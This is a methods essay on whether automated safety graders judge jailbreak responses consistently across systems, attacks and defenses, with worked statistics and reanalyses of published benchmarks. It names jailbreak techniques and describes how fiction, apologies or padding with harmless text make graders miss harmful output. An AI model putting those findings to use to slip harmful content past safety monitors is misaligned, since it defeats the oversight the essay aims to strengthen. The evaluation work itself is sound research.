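| Metric | The quality and the slope | Comparing changes, such as which system gets worse under an attack |
| Scalar | The quality, the slope and the intercept | Comparing levels, and therefore ranking systems |

The formula for a system's observed rate, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × $a$, is already linear in $a$, with the false positive rate as its intercept and Youden's index as its slope. For yes-or-no verdicts, scalar invariance therefore means that the grader has the same error rates on every system compared. The invented example below has metric invariance without scalar invariance. The grader has a Youden's index of 0.6 on both systems, but it wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless responses and 20% of B's.

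| | True rate, plain requests | True rate, under attack | Observed rate, plain requests | Observed rate, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 40% | 11% | 29% |
| System B | 5% | 25% | 23% | 35% |

A is more dangerous than B in both conditions but looks safer in both. The increases are still comparable, since A's true rate rises by 30 points and B's by 20, and their observed rates rise by 18 and 12 points, the same 3:2 ratio.

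*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sends each of 264 harmful requests to a system twice, once unaltered and once transformed by an attack, and compares the grader's verdicts. The grader's false positives cancel in that comparison only if they are equally common on both sets of responses. Attacks often elicit stories, code or encoded text, which may be harder to grade than an ordinary refusal. The benchmark's own grader misses 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 37.9% of harmless ones, and the paper warns that these error rates may vary across systems and attacks. If the grader wrongly flagged 33% of harmless responses to plain requests and 43% of harmless responses to attacks, a model that never gave harmful help would appear 10 percentage points worse under attack.

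Even a requirement as basic as configural invariance can fail. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, estimated the underlying quality that seven language-model graders assigned to texts and images, and plotted it against human scores. For the coherence of summaries, every grader's estimates rose with the human score, although the slopes differed. For the visual quality of edited images, some estimates leveled off or fell as the human score rose. Choi and colleagues conclude that the graders judged the same quality as people in the summaries, on a different scale, but may have judged something else in the images. Their plots compare graders with people, but a safety evaluator with a graded harm scale could draw one for each system. If the line rose for one system and stayed flat for another, that would be a reason not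 to compare any rates.

### One grader across systems, several graders on one scale

A grader must behave the same way with every system for its scores to support a ranking. This is easy to confuse with whether different graders share a scale, which matters when an evaluator compares or pools scores from different graders. The same kind of difference can invalidate the results in one case and be harmless in the other.

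| What differs | Between systems, for one grader | Between graders that each treat all systems alike |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Can reverse the order | Raises or lowers every system's rate; order intact |
| Slope | Can reverse the order | Stretches or shrinks the gaps; order intact if the slope is positive |
| Quality judged | The order may be meaningless | Each grader may correctly rank the systems on a different quality |

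In the last column, averaging the graders' rates also keeps the order, as long as every grader scored every system and they all judge the same quality. The order may change if different graders score different systems.

Graders whose scores correlate similarly with human scores can still differ widely in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most generous grader averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below, a difference of 219 points. Yet all twelve had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school could not have judged a grader's strictness from its correlation.

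New versions of a grader caused the same problem. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A safety team that graded one model in spring and another in autumn could mistake a shift like this for a difference in safety. The team can avoid this by saving all the responses and regrading the old ones whenever the grader changes. It may not be able to keep the old grader, because providers can withdraw access, as happened with Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study.

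Graders can also use quite different scales and still order things similarly. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used social media comments that thousands of people had rated for hate speech on ten questions, from the comment's general sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments, and the paper built one scale from the models' answers and another from people's. The models' scale put much more distance between the most extreme questions, which suggests that the models needed stronger evidence before agreeing that a comment was violent or genocidal. The two scales still ordered the comments very similarly (Spearman's rho = 0.916).

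### Measuring error rates with human labels

The most direct test compares the grader with people, separately for each system.

1. Take a random sample of the responses that the grader flagged and another of those it didn't flag, from every system.
2. Have people label them without seeing the system's name or the grader's verdict.
3. Estimate the grader's true and false positive rates for each system, weighting each label by the number of responses it represents.
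4. Calculate the difference in each error rate between the systems, with a confidence interval.

Skipping the weights can badly distort the result. Suppose a grader flags 200 of a system's 2,000 responses. People label 100 of the flagged responses and find 80 harmful. They also label 200 of the unflagged responses and find 6 harmful.

| | Labeled harmful | Estimated total harmful | Estimated total harmless |
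|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 of 100 | 160 | 40 |
| **Not flagged** | 6 of 200 | 54 | 1,746 |

The estimated TPR is 160 / (160 + 54), or about 75%, and the estimated FPR is 40 / (40 + 1,746), or about 2%. Without weights, the labels would give a TPR of 80/86, or 93%, and an FPR of 20/214, or 9%. The TPR estimate is also very uncertain, because each of the six missed responses stands for nine. A 95% interval for 6 out of 200 runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, which alone allows a TPR from 58% to 86%.

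The number of labels depends on how precisely the evaluator needs to know the difference. For an error rate $p_1$ on one system and $p_2$ on the other, with $n$ labeled responses of the relevant kind from each, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The square root is largest when both rates are 50%. In that worst case, an interval of ±10 points requires about 190 harmful responses from each system to compare the true positive rates, and about 190 harmless responses from each to compare the false positive rates.

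| Width of the 95% interval | Labels of each kind per system, error rates near 50% | Error rates near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 192 | 69 |
| ±5 points | 768 | 277 |
| ±3 points | 2,134 | 768 |

These figures assume separate random samples of harmful and harmless responses. Nobody knows which responses are harmful before labeling them, so more labels are needed in practice. If 5% of a system's responses give harmful help, finding 190 of them by labeling at random would take about 3,800 labels. Oversampling flagged responses finds harmful ones sooner, but as the example above shows, it leaves the number of harmful responses the grader missed uncertain. The TPR matters little when harm is that rare, so most of the labels can be used to check for false positives.

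Safety papers that validate their graders usually have fewer labels than this and pool them over all systems. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labeled 270 responses. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but it divides both error counts, 26 and 10, by all 270 responses. The false negatives should be divided by the number of harmful responses and the false positives by the number of harmless ones. The reported precision of 94.4% implies roughly 195 harmful responses and 75 harmless ones, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, although the paper describes it as rarely too strict.

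*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defense for models that process audio, has a larger sample and reports the full counts. Human raters labeled 500 responses without knowing the model, the defense or the grader's verdict. The grader wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* argues that because nearly all the errors are false alarms, the defense must work at least as well as measured. That follows if the grader's error rates are the same with and without the defense, since the measured improvement would then be about 85% of the true one. But the error table pools all the conditions, so it doesn't show whether the rates are the same. According to the paper, the grader was reacting to the surface topic of a response, and a defended model that refuses in one sentence may mention the topic less and so cause fewer false alarms. If the grader wrongly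 flagged 20% of safe responses without the defense and 10% with it, a defense that left the true rate of unsafe responses at 20% would appear to lower it by 8 points.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) come closer to what a ranking needs in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which reports the grader's false positive and false negative rates separately for each tested model. They tested how well the safeguards of four leading models resist jailbreaks, and estimated the grader's error rates from 600 human-labeled responses. They gave each rate a Wilson interval, which remains sensible when there are few errors, and had 84 disagreements relabeled blind. If the 600 labels were split evenly across the models and between harmful and harmless responses, each model would have 75 of each kind. That would determine the difference between two models' error rates to within 16 percentage points in the worst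 case, or within 10 if the rates are near 10%. An even split may be hard to get, because a well-defended model produces few harmful responses to label, and two of the four models yielded no reliable jailbreak.

Mistakes in the human labels can also make a fair grader look unfair. Suppose the grader is perfect but people mislabel 5% of responses at random. If system A is harmful half the time, people correctly label 47.5% of its responses harmful and wrongly label another 2.5% harmful, so the grader appears to miss 5% of A's harmful responses. If system B is harmful only 5% of the time, people correctly label 4.75% of its responses harmful and wrongly label another 4.75% harmful, so the grader appears to miss half of B's. The remedy is to have several people label each response, or at least to recheck the labels that disagree with the grader. Rechecking only those labels, however, can lower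 the grader's measured errors but never raise them, because nobody looks for mistakes that people and the grader both made.

Labels from another benchmark are a poor substitute for labels from the systems under comparison. Sunkavalli also had 11 of the graders score English essays, and 5 of those graders changed noticeably in strictness relative to human graders. Strictness shifted nearly as much when the graders gave the same Brazilian essays a single overall score instead of using the five-part scoring guide. A safety grader's published error rates may transfer just as poorly to a new attack.

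### Comparing graders without labels

When labels are too expensive, an evaluator can check whether the graders differ from one another in how they treat particular systems. This takes a crossed design. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend fitting a regression model to the individual scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, a suitable model without any favoritism is

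$$\ln\frac{P(\text{flag})}{1-P(\text{flag})} = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_g + u_r$$

where $\nu_s$ describes the system, $\nu_g$ the grader's severity, and $u_r$ the individual response, which several graders have scored. The next step is to add a term $\nu_{sg}$ for each combination of system and grader, and fit the model again. If the larger model predicts left-out verdicts better than the smaller one, the graders probably don't treat the systems alike. The evaluator then looks at the terms themselves, to see which grader departs from the others, on which system and by how much.

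For scores on a scale, the evaluator can add the same terms to the many-facet Rasch model. Educational researchers have long used these terms to check whether examiners are biased toward some groups of pupils, a problem they call *differential rater functioning*.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated scores. In one example, two graders from different model families each seem to prefer the model from their own family. Because the intervals for the separate terms partly overlap, Dubois and colleagues call for more data. An evaluator with a similar result should calculate the interval for the difference directly, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant.

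The variance analysis used rates, but this model measures everything in log-odds, which changes what counts as unequal treatment. The table shows two prompts from Zhang's HarmBench experiment, the most lenient and the strictest on average.

| System | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% | 14.7 | 1.2 |
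| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.8% | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

In percentage points, the strict prompt seems much harder on DeepSeek than on Kimi. In log-odds, it is slightly harder on Kimi. A logistic model therefore treats much of the stretching between these four models as ordinary severity, which suits a question about order. GPT-4.1 still stands out, because the strict prompt hardly changed its rate. This may not be favoritism. GPT-4.1 may simply give fewer borderline responses than the others, for example on copyright, and reading the responses that changed verdict would show whether that is so. (MiniMax M2 has the same rate, 0.5%, under both prompts, but that is only about two responses.)

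The method has found uneven treatment in real data. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of their nine graders and the 14 groups that the hateful comments targeted, such as women, Jews or gay people. Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 13 at the 10% level, the loosest they marked. Some graders were more lenient than expected with comments about Black people, and others were stricter. With nearly 6,000 comments, even small effects can be significant, so the count is better evidence of how common the differences are than of how much they matter.

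The same study shows that question order can change a grader's strictness. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, putting the question about genocide first, most graders became less likely to give high ratings. The change was significant for the four least capable models. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next rating fell by almost half. If this shift affected all comments alike, it would not by itself change their ranking, but it would distort a comparison between comments that the model had rated with different question orders.

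*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used a Rasch model to analyze how seventeen open-weight language models and eight people rated 1,600 summaries from 16 summarization systems. The language models' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with people's, or 0.69 when the comparison included just the experts and the larger models. The paper counted a rating task as hard when the ratings were unusually far from the Rasch model's predictions. For systems that copy sentences from the source, 52% of tasks were hard for the language models and 39% for people. For systems that write new sentences, the figures were 49% and 54%. The graders' consistency depended somewhat on the type of system, but this measure ignores the direction of an error. A grader that is too generous and too harsh equally often scores the same as one that is always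 too generous. For a ranking, averaging the signed errors for each system is better, because only a consistent error in one direction can shift its score.

Like the variance analysis, these models can't detect a bias that all the graders share. If every grader is too lenient with system A, the estimate of A's own term $\nu_s$ will normally absorb that leniency, making A look safer than it is.

Sachdeva and Boudol could detect biases that the graders shared because they fixed the comments' scores at values derived from human ratings. Relative to those scores, all nine graders were too ready to find hatred in comments about Muslims. They also all applied the overall label "hate speech" too readily compared with how they answered the more specific questions. A scale built from the graders' answers alone would have hidden both biases. The human ratings could also be wrong, since people may have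 underrated hatred against Muslims, but using them at least makes the disagreement visible. A safety evaluator can get the same benefit by adding people to the statistical model as extra graders, even if they label only some of the responses. A term for each system then shows whether the automatic graders as a group differ from people more on that system than on the others.

### Changing the style or the policy on purpose

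An evaluator can test whether a grader reacts to style by changing the style of saved responses but not their content, for example by removing a disclaimer or rewriting one system's answer in the other's format. After people confirm that the harmful content is unchanged, the grader judges both versions. It should also judge some of the originals again, to show how often its verdicts change by chance.

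A grader's sensitivity to a style can affect the ranking only if the systems use that style at different rates. Suppose that adding a disclaimer makes a grader 20 percentage points less likely to flag a harmful response. If system A puts disclaimers in 70% of its harmful responses and system B in 10%, the grader's true positive rate will be 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.10), or 12 percentage points, lower for A. If both systems use disclaimers equally often, their true positive rates fall by the same amount. This test can reveal a bias that every grader shares, which comparing graders with one another cannot, but only if the evaluator thinks to test for that bias.

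The grading policy can also change while the responses stay the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested language models that used a written policy and records of agents' actions to judge whether the agents had behaved safely. Weng and colleagues reworded the policy without changing its meaning by rearranging sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if three people all agreed that it preserved six aspects of the policy, such as its scope and exceptions. The graders also judged each case three times under the original wording. Weng and colleagues subtracted the chance changes in verdicts across those repeats from the changes after rewording to get the excess.

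As a control, Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. A grader that ignored the policy would pass the rewording test perfectly, and this control would expose it.

| Grader | Changed on an identical repeat | Excess after equivalent rewording | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
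| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

The policy clearly affected the graders' verdicts. Of the 516 verdicts that changed between its strict and lenient versions, 515 went from unsafe to safe. Some rewordings also changed verdicts when they shouldn't have. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% more of DeepSeek's verdicts than chance did. But for every grader, the average effect of a real change in the policy was at least four times as large as that of rewording it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five, rewording had no measurable effect. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the graders respond to meaningless and meaningful changes with comparable strength.

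Broken output was a bigger problem for Gemini. The program couldn't read its verdicts after many of the rewrites. Counting every unreadable verdict as a change raises Gemini's excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

It is unclear how much any of this threatens a ranking. Weng and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 between safety scores under the original and reworded policies, while 2.9% to 7.4% of cases switched between pass and fail. These figures compare individual cases rather than agents, so they don't show whether rewording affects some agents more than others. For example, if two systems have the same number of responses and rewording changes 5% of all verdicts from unsafe to safe, both systems' unsafe rates could fall by 5 points, or one could fall by 10 while the other stays the same. To tell which happened, an evaluator has to count the changes in each direction separately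 for each system. Different graders changed their verdicts on different cases, so averaging several graders should reduce the effect of any particular wording.

### When a difference is small enough to ignore

All three tests can fail to find a difference because the sample is small. Suppose people label 30 harmful responses from each of two systems, and the grader misses 3 of A's and 7 of B's. The difference isn't statistically significant, so a paper might report that the grader treats the two systems alike. But missed harmful responses make a system look safer, and the grader missed more of B's. The 95% interval for the difference in miss rates runs from about 5 points in A's favor to 32 points in B's. The data are compatible with a grader that treats the systems alike and with one whose errors favor B enough to reverse most rankings.

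To show that two error rates are close, an evaluator has to choose in advance the largest difference that counts as close, called the *equivalence margin*. In the usual test at the 5% level, two rates count as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely inside the margin. Equivalence is a separate question from significance, as Sunkavalli's comparison of old and new grader versions shows. In that comparison, agreement with human scores, measured with a kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, counted as equivalent if it changed by less than 0.02.

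| Version change | 90% interval for the change in agreement | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −0.013 to 0.030 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.021 to −0.001 | Yes | No, but only just |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.128 to −0.090 | Yes | No |

The Llama result is inconclusive, so it doesn't establish that there is no difference. The difference between the Opus models is statistically significant but may be too small to matter. None of the five version changes passed the equivalence test.

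Proving equivalence takes more labels than estimating a difference. If the two error rates are in fact equal to $p$, the number of labeled responses per system for an 80% chance of success with a margin of $\Delta$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a margin of 10 points, this is about 430 in the worst case and about 155 if the error rates are near 10%. For a margin of 4 points, the corresponding figures are about 2,700 and 960.

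The margin should depend on the ranking the evaluator wants to defend. If A's observed rate is 15 points above B's, and the lower confidence limit of that lead is 11, showing that neither of the grader's error rates differs between the systems by more than 10 points is enough to rule out differential error as the explanation. If the lead is only 4 points, the margin has to be smaller than that. This could require thousands of human labels, which few safety evaluations have, so human labels will usually settle only comparisons between clearly different systems.

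A regression model also needs a margin below which an effect counts as negligible. Dubois and colleagues mention a common default of 0.18 in log-odds. That is about 4.5 percentage points at a harmful-response rate of 50%, and about 0.4 points at a rate of 2%. The default therefore allows the largest errors, in percentage points, for systems that respond harmfully about half the time. An evaluator who wants to defend a particular gap between systems should convert that gap into log-odds and use it to set the margin.

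When each system has few labels, *partial pooling* makes the error-rate estimates steadier by estimating them together and pulling the most uncertain ones toward the average. Dubois and colleagues recommend it for graders with few observations. But it assumes that the systems are similar. If the grader makes unusual mistakes on one system, and that system has only 20 labels, its estimate will move toward the others and understate the problem. Partial pooling is therefore a poor basis for concluding that a grader treats a new or unusual system fairly. Collecting more labels from that system would help more than improving the statistical model.

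## Published comparisons of attacks, models and defenses

Few published comparisons include the human labels that these tests require. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 major-conference papers that attacked language models to find their weaknesses. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only 13 used human graders. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grader. A few studies, however, ran several graders on the same responses or had people check the graders' verdicts.

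### Attacks

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 harmful requests. The first grader, keyword matching, counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and the third was Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives each attack's average success rate across the three models, with its rank in parentheses.

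| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% (1) | 62.7% (1) | 2.7% (8) |
| PAIR | 91.3% (2) | 46.0% (2) | 20.7% (6) |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% (3) | 15.3% (4) | 22.7% (5) |
| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 66.0% (4=) | 0.0% (8) | 37.3% (2) |
| GCG | 66.0% (4=) | 21.3% (3) | 26.7% (4) |
| AutoDAN (prompts evolved by search) | 63.3% (6) | 6.7% (5=) | 36.7% (3) |
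| Persuasive arguments | 62.0% (7) | 6.7% (5=) | 52.7% (1) |
| Examples of compliance | 14.0% (8) | 1.3% (7) | 15.3% (7) |

The translation attack ranks first under two graders and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those were only translations. No sensible definition of harmful help would include these, so they are classifier errors, which this attack causes unusually often.

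Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, is 0.67 between the attack rankings from keyword matching and the classifier, but −0.47 between either of those rankings and the rubric grader's. Without the translation attack, the correlation with the rubric grader's ranking is still −0.29, so the order of the other attacks also differs.

The rubric grader's ranking may also be wrong. The grader, Qwen3-30B, wrote the persuasive prompts for the attack that it then ranked first. It also found many successes for DeepInception where the classifier found none, and without human labels we can't tell which grader misjudged the fiction. One informal check favors the rubric grader. In the test that sent each plain request to Llama 2 100 times, its 50% was closer than the classifier's 80% to one researcher's estimate of about 42%.

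The graders also did not always score the same responses. When an attack produced several responses to a request, keyword matching accepted any response without a refusal phrase, the classifier judged one response picked by a separate scoring model, and the rubric grader used the highest score. The number of responses per request also varied by attack, from one to 25. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this version of the translation attack is weak, but it does not support a ranking of the other seven attacks.

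In a simpler comparison, Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with 520 requests and had eight graders judge the same responses. One attack was GCG, and the other altered the model's internal activity to remove its tendency to refuse. The graders' agreement with human labels on the GCG responses ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81, yet all eight scored the second attack higher on both models, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

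OpenAI's Moderation service, the grader with the kappa of 0.21, wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless responses to GCG. Errors alone could explain its 58-point gap on Llama 3 only if it wrongly flagged well over half of the harmless responses to the other attack. That is implausible, so the order of the two attacks is well supported, even though the size of the gap isn't. The result applies to GCG with a small search budget, since Wan and colleagues gave it less computation than its developers had.

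#### What human labels change

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four open-weight models on 100 HarmBench requests, both in plain form and with four attacks. A StrongREJECT classifier screened the responses, and people labeled only those it flagged. The study then multiplied each attack's success rate by the classifier's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. This correction moved Best-of-N from first place to last in one case.

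The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first figure is correct, since the researchers labeled 2,370 responses and hired labelers did another 4,272. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Only about 22% of the responses that the screening classifier flagged were harmful.

Precision equals TPR × $a$ divided by the observed rate, where $a$ is the true rate, so

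$$\text{observed rate}\times\text{precision} = \mathrm{TPR}\times a$$

The correction accounts for false positives but not for harmful responses the classifier missed. If the classifier misses more of one attack's harmful responses than another's, the corrected ranking can still be wrong. Nobody labeled the unflagged responses, so the study's data can't show how many harmful ones were missed.

The correction may also understate the success of attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a request has ten flagged responses, each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful is $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or about 92%, but multiplying by precision gives only 22%. Best-of-N therefore ranks last when one flagged response is enough to count as a success, but it might not if people checked every flagged response.

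The study's best-known finding is that four other graders did little better than chance. They were tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, all flagged by the StrongREJECT classifier. This selection had already removed most ordinary refusals, which are easy to grade. Suppose the classifier flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and another grader is right about half of those and 98% of the rest. That grader is 50% accurate on the flagged responses but 93% accurate overall. The near-chance result therefore applies to a set of responses that are hard to grade, although these responses also do the most to inflate a success rate.

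The study also tested whether agreement between the four graders predicts correctness. If $p$ is the share of graders that call a response harmful, the agreement score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The agreement score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for an even split. Average agreement did not reliably predict accuracy across the 100 requests.

As one remedy, the study proposes ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which graders were most accurate. Restricting the evaluation to these raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. If half the responses are harmful, Youden's index is twice the accuracy minus one, so it would rise to 0.40 from 0.14 or 0.06. Measured gaps between attacks would then be roughly three to seven times as large. But the researchers used the same labels to choose the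 requests and to measure the improvement, so 70% is probably too optimistic. A ranking based on these 41 requests may also not hold for the other 59. A companion dataset, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 responses that at most one of the four graders judged correctly, and is useful for testing new graders.

### Graders compared with people

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common graders on two human-labeled datasets. Five of the six are written procedures for a language model, and Mu ran all five on the same model, so the differences between them come from the procedures. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in the first dataset and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. The StrongREJECT rubric reached 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES's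 developers also created the first dataset, so its labels may reflect their idea of a successful jailbreak, but the developers of a competing grader created the second.

In the second dataset, 73 responses (22%) were harmful, and the JailbreakBench grader flagged about 85 (26%). Its precision was only 64.7%, so about 30 of those flags were false alarms, and it missed about 18 harmful responses. The totals were close because these errors partly cancelled, and they may not cancel equally for every attack.

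*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 human-labeled responses from HarmBench, 45% of them harmful. The table gives the error rates for the HarmBench classifier and three small language models. Its last column shows how large a true gap of 20 percentage points between two systems would appear if a grader's error rates were the same for both.

| Grader | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | All responses flagged | A 20-point gap appears as |
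|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 16 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 1 point |

All four graders would preserve the order of two systems on average, but the last two would need very large samples to detect a difference. These were small models with compressed weights and a prompt that Gao had not tuned, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The HarmBench classifier also had the advantage of being tested on its own validation set. It was right on 90% of Gao's responses and 88% of Mu's first dataset, but close to chance on the flagged responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A grader's published accuracy therefore depends heavily on which responses its developers chose to test it on.

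#### Errors by attack family

Neither comparison shows whether the graders' errors differ by attack. Mu set out to examine this, but the paper gives only overall figures, and Gao's results also combine all the attacks. Even a breakdown by attack would have been imprecise. Mu's first dataset covers five attacks, so if the responses were evenly divided, each attack would have about 40 harmful and 40 harmless ones. With so few responses, the difference in error rates between two attacks could be estimated only to within 13 percentage points, even if the rates were near 10%.

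Other studies suggest that the errors do differ. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, grading accuracy varied considerably between attacks, and the attack that was hardest to judge on one model could be easier to judge on another. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared automated attacks with conversations written by people. GPT-4o, used as a grader, missed none of the harmful responses to automated attacks but missed some that people had obtained, so relying on it alone would have understated how often the human attackers succeeded.

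Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, examined Garak, a program that automatically tests models against many attacks. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and graded the responses twice, once with Garak's built-in graders and once with the language model Grok 4.1. The two sets of verdicts differed on 1.3% to 97% of responses, depending on the category. The difference exceeded 5% in 22 categories and 50% in six.

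Two graders' success rates on the same responses can't differ by more than the share of responses on which the graders disagree. Switching graders could therefore change the success rate by at most 1.3 points in the first of these categories and by as much as 97 in the second. Garak also uses different built-in graders for different attacks, so its success rates mix the strength of an attack with the severity of its grader and are a poor basis for ranking attack categories. Comparing several models within one category is safer, because the same built-in grader scores all of them.

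### Models

The responses that Wan and colleagues collected include a reversal between two models. The figures below are for GCG.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Success rate, HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Harmful responses the classifier caught | 17 of 22 | 10 of 26 |
| Success rate, OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Harmless responses Moderation flagged | 11 of 498 | 34 of 494 |

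The human labels show little difference between the two models, but the HarmBench classifier makes Llama 3 look safer and Moderation makes it look more dangerous. The classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's harmful responses, 14 of which answered requests for misinformation such as fake news. Moderation scores a response without the request as input, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The gap between the models under Moderation was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons, so a significance test would not have revealed the error.

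The other six graders scored the models within one point of each other, so running several graders would have revealed the problem. One person made all the human labels, and another person might have set a different threshold, particularly for fake news.

#### Style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how style affects graders. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, a news report or a story. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases. Lists made little difference to the graders, but stories raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36.

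This could affect a ranking. Suppose one model writes in the original style and gives harmful help in 30% of its responses, while another writes stories and gives harmful help in 40%. The measured error rates imply these results.

| Grader | Harmful responses missed, original and story | Harmless responses flagged, original and story | Measured rate, safer model | Measured rate, more dangerous model |
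|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% and 36% | 22% and 14% | 42% | 34% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% and 70% | 10% and 4% | 22% | 14% |
| WildGuard | 2% and 12% | 12% and 6% | 38% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% and 2% | 12% and 18% | 37% | 50% |

The first two graders reverse the order, WildGuard shows almost no gap, and Llama Guard 3 shows a larger gap than the real one. With the HarmBench classifier, the storytelling model would have to give harmful help in about 56% of its responses to look as dangerous as the other. These error rates are rough because they come from only 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. The example also assumes that one model always tells stories and the other never does, which is more plausible for two attacks, one of which asks for fiction, than for two ordinary models.

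Apologies can have a similar effect. *Safer or Luckier?* tested eleven language models as graders that chose the safer of two responses. When the two were identical except that one began with an apology, one grader preferred the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference of up to 98%. The effect was much smaller when the responses came from two different models: adding an apology to every response from one model changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Real models would differ less than that in how often they apologize. If one apologized in 60% of its responses and the other in 20%, the shift would be roughly 6 points for the most sensitive grader, which could reverse a close comparison but not a lopsided one. Command R penalized the apology by 8 points, so a mixed panel of graders would partly cancel the bias.

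The effect of response length on graders depends on what is added. *Safer or Luckier?* reworded responses to make them longer without changing their meaning, and win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Eiras and colleagues instead added harmless text after the response. This doubled the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate to 0.24, and much longer additions raised it to 0.94. WildGuard missed every harmful response. A model that surrounds harmful instructions with pages of harmless advice could therefore seem safer than one that gives the instructions alone.

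#### Comparisons that hold up

Some model rankings are more reliable. Averaged over the eight attacks of Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three models under every grader, with rates of 87%, 28% and 47% under the three graders. Qwen3 came second and Llama 2 third, but they were only three points apart under the classifier.

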